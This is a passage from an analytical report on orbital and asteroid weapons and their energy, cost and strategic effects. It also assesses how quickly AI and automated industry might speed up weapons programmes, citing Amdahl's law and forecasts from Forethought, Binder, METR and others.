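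Even a ten-tonne rod in orbit carries less energy than 100 tonnes of TNT, and it loses most of that to the air on the way down, though popular accounts sometimes compare these rods to small nuclear weapons. In 2003 the US Air Force described a rod about 6 metres long and 30 centimetres thick that would land at ten times the speed of sound. It would weigh over 8 tonnes and hit with the energy of about 12 tonnes of TNT. A conventional bomb of the same weight would do similar damage.

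A rod's energy also has to come from the rocket that launched it. Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Space Weapons Earth Wars* that putting such weapons into orbit and bringing them down again would take about 50 times their weight in fuel. Air forces in the 1991 Gulf War reportedly had a similar ratio, burning 40 tonnes of fuel for every tonne of bombs they dropped.

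Tungsten rods dropped from orbit would be impractical as weapons of mass destruction. Delivering one megaton of energy would require about 140,000 tonnes of rods, nearly two years of the world's tungsten production. Rockets currently lift only a few thousand tonnes a year, so launching the rods would take decades. At the launch price of $1,600 a kilogram that Pimpale gives, launching them would cost about $220 billion. Even at the $100 a kilogram he hopes for, it would cost $14 billion, hundreds of times the $20 million or so that another nuclear warhead might cost.

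Vernon, in *Current Paradigm of Warfare's Future*, is more optimistic about ordinary military uses. He argues that very cheap launches would let the United States drop iron rods for about the same cost per unit of explosive power as artillery shells. His formula for kinetic energy omits the factor of one half, so it doubles the rods' actual power. Even if he is right about the cost, the rods would only be a substitute for artillery.

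Such weapons could still be useful against a few kinds of target. Preston and colleagues considered a metre-long, 100-kilogram tungsten rod that could pierce about 1.5 metres of steel or nearly 3 metres of stone. They thought it would work against ships, tall buildings, aircraft shelters and missile silos, but not against runways or deeply buried bunkers. The rods would be very hard to shoot down. Preston and colleagues expected the weapons to appeal more to a country that wanted global reach without building a fleet of bombers and aircraft carriers than to the United States, which can already strike almost anywhere.

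A large constellation of rods could affect nuclear deterrence by threatening missile silos with little warning and without using nuclear weapons. A satellite fires its rocket only briefly to send a rod down, and Preston and colleagues estimated that a country would need about two dozen low satellites to watch for this, compared with three to six high ones to detect missile launches everywhere. Submarines and hidden missile trucks, the hardest targets in a disarming strike, would survive.

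Metal rods dropped from orbit could not come close to causing extinction. A rod does almost all its damage in the direction it is travelling, so it makes a deep hole rather than flattening a neighbourhood, and it produces no fallout. Matching the 50 megatons exploded in the largest of the India–Pakistan wars described earlier would take about 7 million tonnes of metal in orbit, and the rods would still start far fewer fires.

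### Nuclear warheads in orbit

The Soviet Union's fractional orbital bombardment system, in service from 1969 to 1983, was a missile that would have put a warhead into low orbit and brought it down before it had gone all the way round the Earth. Ordinary Soviet missiles would have flown high over the Arctic, where American radars were positioned to detect them. The orbital missile could have approached from the south at a lower altitude, so radar would have detected it later, but it was less accurate and carried a smaller warhead. American satellites that could detect the launch soon removed much of its advantage.

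In 2021 China tested something similar. According to American officials, a rocket carried a hypersonic glider most of the way round the world before the glider came down in China, a journey of about 40,000 kilometres. The Chinese government said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

Neither country left a warhead in orbit. Weapons kept there permanently could cut the warning time further, and Pimpale suggests they might reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Preston and colleagues estimated 20 to 30 minutes for conventional weapons, and calculated that a country would need about six satellites in orbit for each one it wanted within reach of its target. More satellites or more fuel could shorten the delay but would cost more. A missile submarine near the enemy's coast can already strike within ten minutes.

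Secrecy may be the more distinctive advantage. Pimpale imagines a country disguising its orbital warheads as satellites with another purpose, such as a data centre in space. He says the country could not deploy the warheads openly because the Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and he admits that a spy could expose the plan. But large commercial constellations would make the disguise more believable, since a rival could not easily inspect every satellite. A rival that did discover the warheads might conclude that an attack was close.

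A warhead from orbit would produce the same blast, fallout and soot as one of equal power delivered by a missile. Whether people survived a nuclear war would depend on how many warheads exploded and what they hit. Stationing warheads in space would mainly affect whether leaders had time to recognise a false alarm.

### A nuclear explosion among the satellites

American officials believe Russia is developing an orbital nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. The claim became public on 14 February 2024, when the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked President Biden to declassify information about a threat, according to *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (2024) by PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. PISM noted at the time that the details were incomplete and left unclear whether the system would have a nuclear warhead or a nuclear power source.

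The United States set off such an explosion in 1962, when it detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. There was no air to carry a blast wave, but the bomb gave off intense radiation, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of the electrons it produced. Several satellites failed over the following months after passing through these electrons. The explosion's pulse of radio energy also disrupted some electrical equipment in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

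A modern attack might look much the same, but with thousands more satellites exposed to it. American analysts have simulated an explosion of 500 kilotons to 2 megatons at about 400 kilometres, according to *In the USA, they simulated a Russian nuclear explosion in space*. David (2026) reported in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) warned such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites.

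How long the damage would last is less clear. Mike Turner, a Republican congressman from Ohio, told an interviewer that low orbit could be unusable for up to a year, according to Fortune (2025). The DIA thinks the radiation zones could last for years and keep destroying satellites, according to Origo's *Putyin új fegyvere az egész világot térdre kényszerítheti* (2026). Both could be right, because operators might start launching replacements before the radiation had fully faded. The duration would also depend on the bomb's yield, the altitude of the explosion and how well engineers had protected the satellites.

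Public accounts of Russia's progress differ. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said only that the Russians were "thinking about" putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing nuclear weapons satellite* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency, using information up to July, says Russia is developing a satellite to carry one.

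In November 2026, the German broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Russia had built a satellite called Sputnik-S several years earlier and was storing it near Moscow. According to Prothom Alo's *পারমাণবিক অস্ত্রবাহী স্যাটেলাইট কী, মহাকাশে বিস্ফোরণ ঘটলে কী ধরনের বিপর্যয় হতে পারে*, the story came from intelligence shared by some NATO members early that month, indicating that a launch was possible within 60 days. On 23 November, Zoria (2026), in *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024*, reported that the launch could come in December and that Germany's foreign intelligence service and armed forces agreed with the assessment.

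The Kremlin dismissed these reports as the work of unnamed sources. President Putin had earlier said Russia did not intend to deploy nuclear weapons in space, according to PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service*. The reports describe an expected launch, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them.

The best public evidence of a programme is Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Star's *US assesses Russia launched space weapon in path of American satellite* (2024) reported that US officials link it to the nuclear project. It is not thought to be a weapon itself. The Jerusalem Post describes it as a radar satellite that also tests the effects of radiation, and says tracking companies later saw it tumbling as if out of control.

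### From lost satellites to nuclear war

Losing thousands of satellites would disrupt communications, navigation, weather forecasts and financial services. Some people would die, for example because emergency services could not communicate or a storm arrived without warning. But farms, power stations and most communication cables are on the ground, so the loss would be a severe economic shock rather than a direct threat to human survival. An explosion over a populated region could also damage its power grid. Aird and Aldred rate weapons designed to cause such damage as medium in importance for nuclear risk, and anti-satellite weapons in general as medium to low.

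Their second rating may be too low for a weapon that disables so many satellites at once. Stein (2026) explains in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Soviet and Russian planners have treated attacks on American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. The early targets were the few satellites that warned of missile launches. American leaders who suddenly lost their satellites might therefore think missiles were about to follow, and would have fewer ways to check.

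The American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank, tested how the United States might respond in two workshops in May 2025. The participants were former officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, and people from the satellite industry. Military Times' *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026) summarises the results of four scenarios. In the first, the United States could not tell whether a suspicious satellite carried a bomb and was at high risk of escalating too soon. In the second, Russia announced that it had a bomb in orbit and made demands, and the participants found no good response.

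The other two scenarios began with an explosion, one in low orbit and the other in the much higher orbit that many communications satellites use. The higher explosion was a Chinese demonstration during a crisis over Taiwan. The participants found no existing way to recover from either. These were discussions among Americans about hypothetical events, so they are better evidence of gaps in American planning than of what Russia or China would do.

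A Russian attack would also damage Russia's own satellites and China's, although Fortune reports that both countries are thought to depend less on the kinds of satellite at risk. That damage makes a surprise attack in peacetime unlikely. The threat would be more believable if Russia were losing a war or feared for its nuclear deterrent.

The weapon could also defeat a large missile defence in space, such as Pimpale's constellation of 100,000 interceptors, because a few nuclear explosions might disable much of it. Engineers could protect the interceptors against radiation, but this would make each one heavier and more expensive. A country that feared such a constellation would therefore have a reason to put nuclear weapons in orbit or keep missiles ready to launch them there.

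Other anti-satellite weapons attack one satellite at a time. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes launched into low orbit in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four in orbits that matched those of American national security satellites. In September 2026 the U.S. Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States also has weapons in orbit, according to Military Times. An attack on an early-warning satellite with one of these weapons could still provoke a crisis, but it would leave most other satellites working.

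### Lasers and giant mirrors

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, but it spreads out and weakens with distance. Preston and colleagues estimated that a laser in space would need millions of watts and a mirror about 10 metres across to destroy targets on or near the ground. A factory welding laser uses a few thousand watts at most, and optics less than 10 centimetres wide. Preston's team compared the weapon to a large space telescope that would have to stay perfectly steady while attached to a running rocket engine.

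Even then it could damage only fairly delicate things, such as missiles in flight, aircraft and fuel tanks. In one of Preston and colleagues' examples, a constellation of 24 lasers destroyed between one and six medium-range missiles from a group launched together, depending on where the satellites were. They warned that different assumptions about the missiles could change these numbers by a factor of ten or more.

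Lasers in orbit would have too little energy to kill people on a mass scale. The chemical lasers studied would use 2 to 3 kilograms of fuel for every megajoule in the beam, so a kilogram of fuel would deliver about a tenth as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. A ten-megawatt laser would have to fire continuously for 13 years to deliver the energy of a one-megaton bomb.

Sunlight needs no fuel, but a mirror in orbit could not focus it to a small spot on the ground. The Sun is half a degree wide in the sky, so its reflected light spreads by the same angle. From 1,000 kilometres up, the bright spot would be at least 9 kilometres wide. To add as much light as the Sun provides, the mirror would have to look as large as the Sun from the ground.

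| Height of mirror | Smallest spot on the ground | Mirror width to add one Sun's light | Mirror width to add ten Suns' light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 9 km | 9 km | 29 km |
| 36,000 km | 330 km | 330 km | 1,050 km |

Ten times normal sunlight is close to the level at which wood can catch fire from a spark. A mirror 29 kilometres wide would cover about 680 square kilometres, and its reflective film alone might weigh 7,000 tonnes. At that height it would pass out of range of any city within minutes. A mirror 36,000 kilometres up could stay over the same part of the Earth, but it would have to be about as wide as the distance from London to Berlin, or slightly wider. In 1945 magazines described a German idea for burning cities with a mirror of 9 square kilometres at a height of 8,200 kilometres. That mirror would have brightened the ground by about 0.2 per cent.

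A satellite with a solar-powered laser could avoid this limit, because a laser beam spreads much less than sunlight. To deliver a megaton a day, the beam would need 48 gigawatts, about a tenth of average American electricity output. If the system turned 20 per cent of the sunlight into laser light, it would need nearly 180 square kilometres of solar panels and a way to get rid of a huge amount of waste heat.

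Starting a fire takes much less energy than the fire releases, so a weapon of this size might eventually burn enough cities to cause something like nuclear winter. However, the target country would have years to notice the weapon being built, and such a large, fragile structure would be easy to hit. A state that wanted to burn cities could do it much sooner with nuclear weapons.

### Why asteroid defence could be dangerous

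An asteroid could be far more destructive than any weapon humanity has built. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the NASA asteroid researcher Steven Ostro, estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people and end agriculture. It would do so by throwing enough dust into the stratosphere to darken and cool most of the planet, much like a nuclear winter. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was perhaps 10 kilometres wide, and about three-quarters of all species died out with them.

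Sagan and Ostro gave the energy of the 1.5-kilometre asteroid as 100,000 megatons, while the assumptions behind the first table in this section would give about 220,000. Differences in density and speed can easily explain the gap. The table in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives 8 million megatons for asteroids 300 to 500 metres wide, which is about a thousand times too high, since the upper end of that range should be about 8,000 megatons. Asteroids of that size would be catastrophic for a region and might affect the climate, but they would be far less destructive than the one that killed the dinosaurs.

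Sagan and Ostro warned that anyone who learns to push an asteroid away from the Earth also learns to push one towards it. They estimated that natural impacts large enough to disrupt civilisation happen once every few hundred thousand years, so the chance of such an impact in the next century is about one in a few thousand. Deflection technology can at best remove this small risk. If there is even a one in a thousand chance per century that somebody will misuse the technology, developing it early does more harm than good.

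They also argued that waiting would do little harm. Astronomers could find almost all the large asteroids first, and would probably have decades of warning before an impact. If they found a threatening one, people could develop the technology then. They accepted that this would not work for comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning, but thought a defence against those was beyond anyone's means.

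To show that misuse was possible, they worked with other scientists on an asteroid called 1991 OA. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could steer it into the Earth in 2070. Among the hundred or so known asteroids at least a kilometre wide, they expected only about one a century to pass close enough to be steered into the Earth. But they thought there were about 2,000 asteroids of that size, so an attacker with a complete catalogue might have to wait only a few years.

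Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids and now estimate that about 900 are at least a kilometre wide. At Sagan and Ostro's rate, an attacker would have about nine opportunities a century. None of the known asteroids of this size is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, which makes an early defence against them even less urgent and supports Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait.

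### What DART showed

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. It was the first time anyone had measurably changed the path of an asteroid. The European Space Agency planned a follow-up mission, Hera, to examine the results in 2026, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*.

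Such a tiny change can matter because its effect grows with time. A push along an asteroid's path changes how long it takes to go round the Sun, so it arrives at each later point early or late. As a rough rule,

displacement ≈ 3 × change in speed × lead time.

Changing an asteroid's speed by 2.7 millimetres a second would shift its position by about 2,600 kilometres in ten years. Shifting it by the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, would take about 25 years.

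A rocky asteroid a kilometre wide has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so DART would move it only about 8 kilometres in ten years. Moving it by the Earth's radius in that time would take roughly 800 such spacecraft. If the asteroid were going to miss the Earth by the distance to the Moon, making it hit would mean changing its speed by about 0.4 metres a second, which would take about 48,000 spacecraft. A programme like DART can therefore protect people from small asteroids without giving anyone the means to destroy civilisation.

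Nuclear explosives could provide a much larger push. Sagan and Ostro thought the only sensible method was a series of explosions, with careful measurements after each, because a single push of more than about a metre a second would break the asteroid apart. For an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, an attacker might need 60,000 megatons, which is a thousand times what Sagan and Ostro calculated for 1991 OA and far more than all the world's warheads could supply.

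### Objections to asteroids as weapons

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, argues that asteroids would make very poor weapons. An attacker would have to wait for a suitable one, could use it only once and would find it hard to hide. The attack would take so long that the reason for it might be gone before the asteroid arrived. A large impact would also devastate the attacker's own country.

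The shortage of suitable asteroids is mainly a shortage of large ones. Founders Pledge quotes Preston and colleagues' estimate that an attacker who waited a month or two could regularly find a smaller asteroid with the energy of a nuclear weapon, from tens of kilotons to many megatons. But the asteroid would take at least several months to arrive, and diverting it would require extensive industry in space. A country with nuclear weapons would gain nothing from this. Founders Pledge suggests that rods in orbit would achieve similar effects more reliably, but they could match only very small asteroids.

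The strongest technical objection to using an asteroid as a weapon is the precision required. The Earth is a small target, and almost any mistake would make the asteroid miss. If an attacker had to move an asteroid by the distance to the Moon over ten years, an error of less than 2 per cent in the total push would be enough to shift the point of arrival by the Earth's radius. The attacker would have to keep measuring and correcting the orbit, which would give other countries more chances to notice.

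Founders Pledge also argues that defenders would have the advantage, because they can push the asteroid in almost any direction while the attacker needs one particular path. That advantage depends on how early the defenders start. With ten years left, moving an asteroid by the Earth's radius requires changing its speed by about 7 millimetres a second, but with one year left it requires ten times as much. Defenders who had followed Sagan and Ostro's advice not to build the technology in advance might not be ready in time.

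Astronomers might not notice the change of orbit early enough. Sagan and Ostro expected many countries to watch an asteroid like 1991 OA as it came close, but doubted that they would share all their data or look for nuclear explosions hundreds of millions of kilometres away. An attacker might also hide the explosions behind the asteroid. Telescopes have improved greatly since 1994, and amateur and professional astronomers around the world now track these objects, so keeping a change of orbit secret for years would be much harder.

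States will probably not use asteroids as weapons, because they would be harmed too, but that would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone. Sagan and Ostro pointed to Hitler's orders in 1945 to destroy what Germans needed to survive. Founders Pledge replies that such a person would have cheaper and easier options, particularly biological weapons. This reply is convincing today, because only a few organisations can send anything to an asteroid.

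### Deudney's argument about space colonies

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the strongest case for worrying about asteroids as weapons in the longer term. His book *Dark Skies* (2020), as summarised by Founders Pledge, argues that bombardment becomes more plausible once people have settled other parts of the solar system. A colony on Mars could attack the Earth without ruining its own home. It would also be closer to the main asteroid belt, and its people would depend on space technology and know it well.

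If asteroids also became valuable for their metals, water and other resources, companies might move them routinely, and the equipment for an attack would already exist for peaceful reasons. Deudney worries that separate settlements could develop very different values, and that deterrence between them would be difficult because Earth is easier to hit than a small colony. Founders Pledge notes that some settlements might be run by AI.

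Founders Pledge doubts that a colony would regard the whole Earth as its enemy. Political divisions on Earth might continue in space, and colonists might want to capture the Earth's resources or protect their allies there. A society able to move large asteroids could probably also build faster and more accurate weapons. These points make an attack seem less likely, but they apply less to the groups Deudney worries about, which want to destroy the Earth. Those groups would not need an asteroid to be precise as long as it hit the planet.

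This danger depends on a self-sufficient settlement, since a colony that relied on supplies from Earth would destroy itself by attacking the planet. Nobody has built even a small permanent base on another world, so Martin's range of 10 to 30 years for orbital weapons seems too short for Deudney's scenario unless AI greatly speeds up construction in space.

### Where AI would make the most difference

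Cheaper launches would make it easier to put almost anything in orbit, including weapons. AI could reduce the cost of designing and testing rockets and satellites, so a country could afford more lasers, rods or disguised warheads. But AI would not change how much energy rods and laser fuel can carry. Launch costs are already a minor obstacle for nuclear weapons, because one rocket can put a bomb in orbit that endangers thousands of satellites.

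Autonomous construction would matter much more for mirrors, solar-powered lasers and the industry needed to move large asteroids. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes, and astronauts from several countries took more than a decade to assemble it. The film alone for the 29-kilometre-wide mirror would weigh at least 16 times as much. Robots that could build and repair such structures without people nearby would remove one of the main practical barriers, especially if they could use material from the Moon or asteroids so that not everything had to be launched from Earth.

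Navigation is a smaller obstacle. DART steered itself for its last four hours because radio instructions from Earth would have been too slow, and it did so without anything like today's AI. Better AI systems could find more asteroids in telescope images, predict their paths and control several spacecraft around a single asteroid at once. They could also help defenders spot an asteroid that had left its expected path.

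The most important change for an asteroid attack would come if AI-run mining companies could routinely move kilometre-sized asteroids. An attacker could then take over existing equipment, perhaps by hacking it, without first building a space industry. Most of the warning now would come from years of visible preparation, but that work would already have been done as ordinary business. Other countries would have to notice a suspicious course change among many legitimate ones.

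## How quickly could AI remove the obstacles?

AI is likely to speed up the thinking in a weapons programme much sooner than the testing, building and launching. If AI and robots could do almost all human work, a government might multiply its stock of existing weapons within a decade or so. Nobody can give a similar estimate for a nanofactory or a pure fusion weapon, because both depend on experiments that have not yet succeeded.

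### Where each weapon would get stuck

A weapons programme has roughly five stages. Scientists develop a theory of how the weapon would work, engineers turn the theory into a design, and experiments test whether the design works. Factories then produce the weapon, and armed forces deploy it, which includes training people to use it. The stages overlap, and a failed experiment often means revising the design or the theory.

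Production limits the size of a nuclear arsenal. The theory behind the weapons is more than 80 years old and states have already tested their designs, so a government that wants more warheads needs factories and, eventually, more fissile material.

Pure fusion weapons and nanoweapons are still at the experimental stage. No compact device has ignited fusion fuel without a fission explosion, and no machine can yet place molecules quickly and reliably enough to build another machine. After a breakthrough, a pure fusion weapon would still need a production line, while a working nanofactory could make more nanofactories.

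A disarming first strike depends mostly on production and deployment. The satellites, interceptors and underwater drones use known physics, but the attacker would have to build huge numbers of them and make them work together before its rival adapted.

The obstacles vary most among space weapons. The major nuclear powers already have almost everything they would need to set off a nuclear explosion among satellites. Giant mirrors and solar-powered lasers would need an industry that can build in orbit. An attacker using a large asteroid would have to wait months or years after the last push for it to arrive, however good the attacker's AI was.

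### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers that divide a task among several processors. If a programme would normally take T years, and AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, then

time needed = T × (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose that 60 per cent of a ten-year programme is desk work and that AI speeds up that work tenfold. The six years of desk work shrink to about seven months, but the other four years remain, so the programme takes 4.6 years. Even if the desk work took no time, the programme would still take four years.

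| Share of a ten-year programme that is desk work | Time needed if desk work is ten times as fast | Time needed if desk work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Pimpale applies the law to his own scenario and says that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up weapons research, because the people running the experiments could not return results fast enough.

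AI could also shorten the physical work. If it chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the four years of physical work in the example might become two, and the whole programme would take 2.6 years. Robots that ran the experiments faster would have a similar effect.

The formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another. When they overlap, the total time depends on the longest chain of tasks in which each must finish before the next can start. In the Manhattan Project, the designers of the uranium bomb finished months before Oak Ridge had made enough uranium for it, so faster design work would not have made the Hiroshima bomb ready any sooner.

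### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues in detail for much faster change. It claims that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen in less than ten years.

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. The paper estimates that the total research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort would start growing at a rate closer to AI's. According to the paper, AI will probably reach that point within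 two decades and might do so within one.

Extra researchers bring diminishing returns because the easier discoveries come first and people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. After allowing for both, the paper calculates that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold in that time. It rounds this up to 1,000, then multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, to get 10,000. The paper gives inconsistent growth figures for its conservative scenario, ten million-fold in one place and ten billion-fold in another, but even the lower figure is far more than 10,000.

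For weapons, multiplying by ten is the doubtful step. The number is a guess, and using it means assuming that enough extra thinking can replace experiments. In the ten-year example, extra thinking alone could never reduce the total below four years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests ways to reduce the physical part. AI could re-examine old data and replace some experiments with simulations. It could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to plan the most informative experiments. People could move into laboratory work under AI direction, and robots could take over later. These methods seem plausible in fields where experiments are cheap and can run in parallel.

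The paper also points out that there could be a century of overall progress in a decade, even with none in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced far enough. That may be true of the average, but a particular weapon needs progress in its own field. Mathematics could advance by a century while the lasers needed to ignite a fusion capsule still filled a building.

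Progress could be faster still if AI improved AI, creating a software feedback loop. For the loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. If the first AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage an improvement of only half, the gains fade quickly. The paper uses data on past improvements in several kinds of software to put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

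Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies another possible cause of delay. If the number of AI researchers grows extremely quickly, the difficulty of using so many on a project at once may limit progress. People have had centuries to learn how to organise large research teams, but organising millions of AI workers would be a new problem, which AI might help to solve.

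A feedback loop would affect these weapons mainly by making capable AI arrive sooner. A government with that AI would still need test sites, factories and rockets.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's researchers distinguish this burst of new knowledge from an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, factories and power stations without more human workers. The industrial explosion matters more for weapons that already exist, because a government could use it to build more of them without any new science.

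In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tried to calculate how fast this growth could be. He started from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and the buildings and equipment each one used. He then assumed that robots and computers did all the work, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. In his model, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

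Today's economy doubles only every few decades because building more factories is of little use without people to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If an economy could manufacture its own workers, it would make sense to reinvest much more. On Binder's figures, output would double every 20 months even if only half of it were reinvested.

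| Estimate | Doubling time | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, fully automated economy | About 1 year | American production methods of 2017 |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years | Today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants |
| Binder, electricity supply during the changeover | About 4 years, then 2 | A simpler model that starts from today's economy |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A few years, or even months | Current rates of making factories and robots |
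| The same paper's fastest case | Days or weeks | How quickly living things reproduce |

The comparison with living things is much weaker evidence than Binder's tables. Bacteria and insects show that complicated structures can copy themselves in days, but they do not make steel, computer chips or missiles. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses doubling every week. In its three phases, AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories copy themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing (APM) takes over. The last phase isn't evidence that APM is coming soon, because it could begin only after someone had invented APM.

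In Binder's own forecast, growth starts slowly. Total production takes several years to double because few suitable robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Meanwhile, robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

He also considers the possibility that AI cannot do every task. If one task in 20 still needed a person, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This reasoning holds for the quantity of output but not for the time a sequence of steps takes, because a one-year endurance test still takes a year with 20 times as many technicians.

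*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a far larger industrial base could support a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. Those doublings would take 14 years if industry followed Binder's path for electricity, with four years for the first doubling, two for the second and one for each after that.

But a government would not have to wait for the whole economy to grow, since it could devote a larger share of its existing industry to weapons, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. An industrial explosion would make a build-up cheaper and make a larger one possible, but a dangerous build-up could happen without an industrial explosion.

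Binder's method also covers only goods that industry was already making in 2017, so it provides no growth rate for nanofactories or pure fusion weapons.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI from any effect on society, and that both the benefits and the harms come when people put AI to use. They do not predict that AI will stop improving.

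Their chain has four stages: developers build a better model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws change to make proper use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan estimates in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, that AI will transform society "over decades".

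Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could remove the obstacles quickly by improving itself. Many of the obstacles, such as regulations and the time trials take, lie outside the AI, so a better algorithm would not change them.

Some obstacles are gaps in knowledge that AI cannot fill by reading. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the essay, highlights the essay's point that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten and keep some of the rest as trade secrets. The commentary adds that in many fields, AI will need feedback from real use to improve.

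The American nuclear weapons programme has already run into this problem. In the 2000s it needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the people who knew had retired or left. The new batches failed until researchers discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity. Its original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. An AI adviser might have suspected the cause sooner, but people would still have had to make and test new batches.

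Buying weapons is slow too. Governments have to agree on budgets, choose contractors and test what they receive. Even the United States, which has been building intercontinental missiles since the 1950s, is years behind schedule on its new Sentinel missile.

The argument that removing the obstacles would take decades is weaker for weapons than for most products. An airline needs the agreement of regulators, unions and passengers before it changes how it flies, but a frightened government can overrule almost everyone. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives examples of what governments have achieved under pressure. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and 2.8-fold a year once it mobilised. But even with enormous government funding,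 the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. He thinks a few years' delay matters little compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But the delay could greatly reduce the danger by giving rivals time to adapt and governments time to negotiate.

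Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. They want societies to keep limits on AI that the technology cannot remove by itself. If governments removed those limits in an arms race, their forecast of slow change would lose much of its support.

### Fast gains in software and mathematics

AI has so far improved fastest at work it can do entirely on a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. This length was doubling about every seven months when Forethought published its paper in 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, METR had measured a length of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tests were unreliable beyond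 that.

A working month is about 170 hours, a little more than three doublings beyond 16 hours. If the trend continued at a rate between those two, AI would reach month-long tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. But the trend is measured mostly on software tasks with clear goals, and a success rate of one half is poor for an engineer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that real researchers have to choose between directions, work with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

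AI companies are already automating part of their own research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and the 26 per cent figure warrants some caution because Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it.

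Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only about a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

These figures measure how much work AI does, so they also do not show that a self-sustaining feedback loop has begun. Such a loop depends on how much better the next AI becomes for each doubling of effort. A laboratory could automate nearly all its research and still find each improvement harder than the last.

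Binder reports that AI systems have begun to prove results on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. Pimpale is less confident about hardware. He says current AI is poor at physical reasoning because it lacks suitable data, since people seldom write down how everyday objects behave. He expects AI companies to pay for such data if physical reasoning becomes valuable. He adds that most assessments find AI strong in specialist knowledge but weak in creativity, which may be what pure fusion and nanofactories need.

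### Slower gains in robots and laboratories

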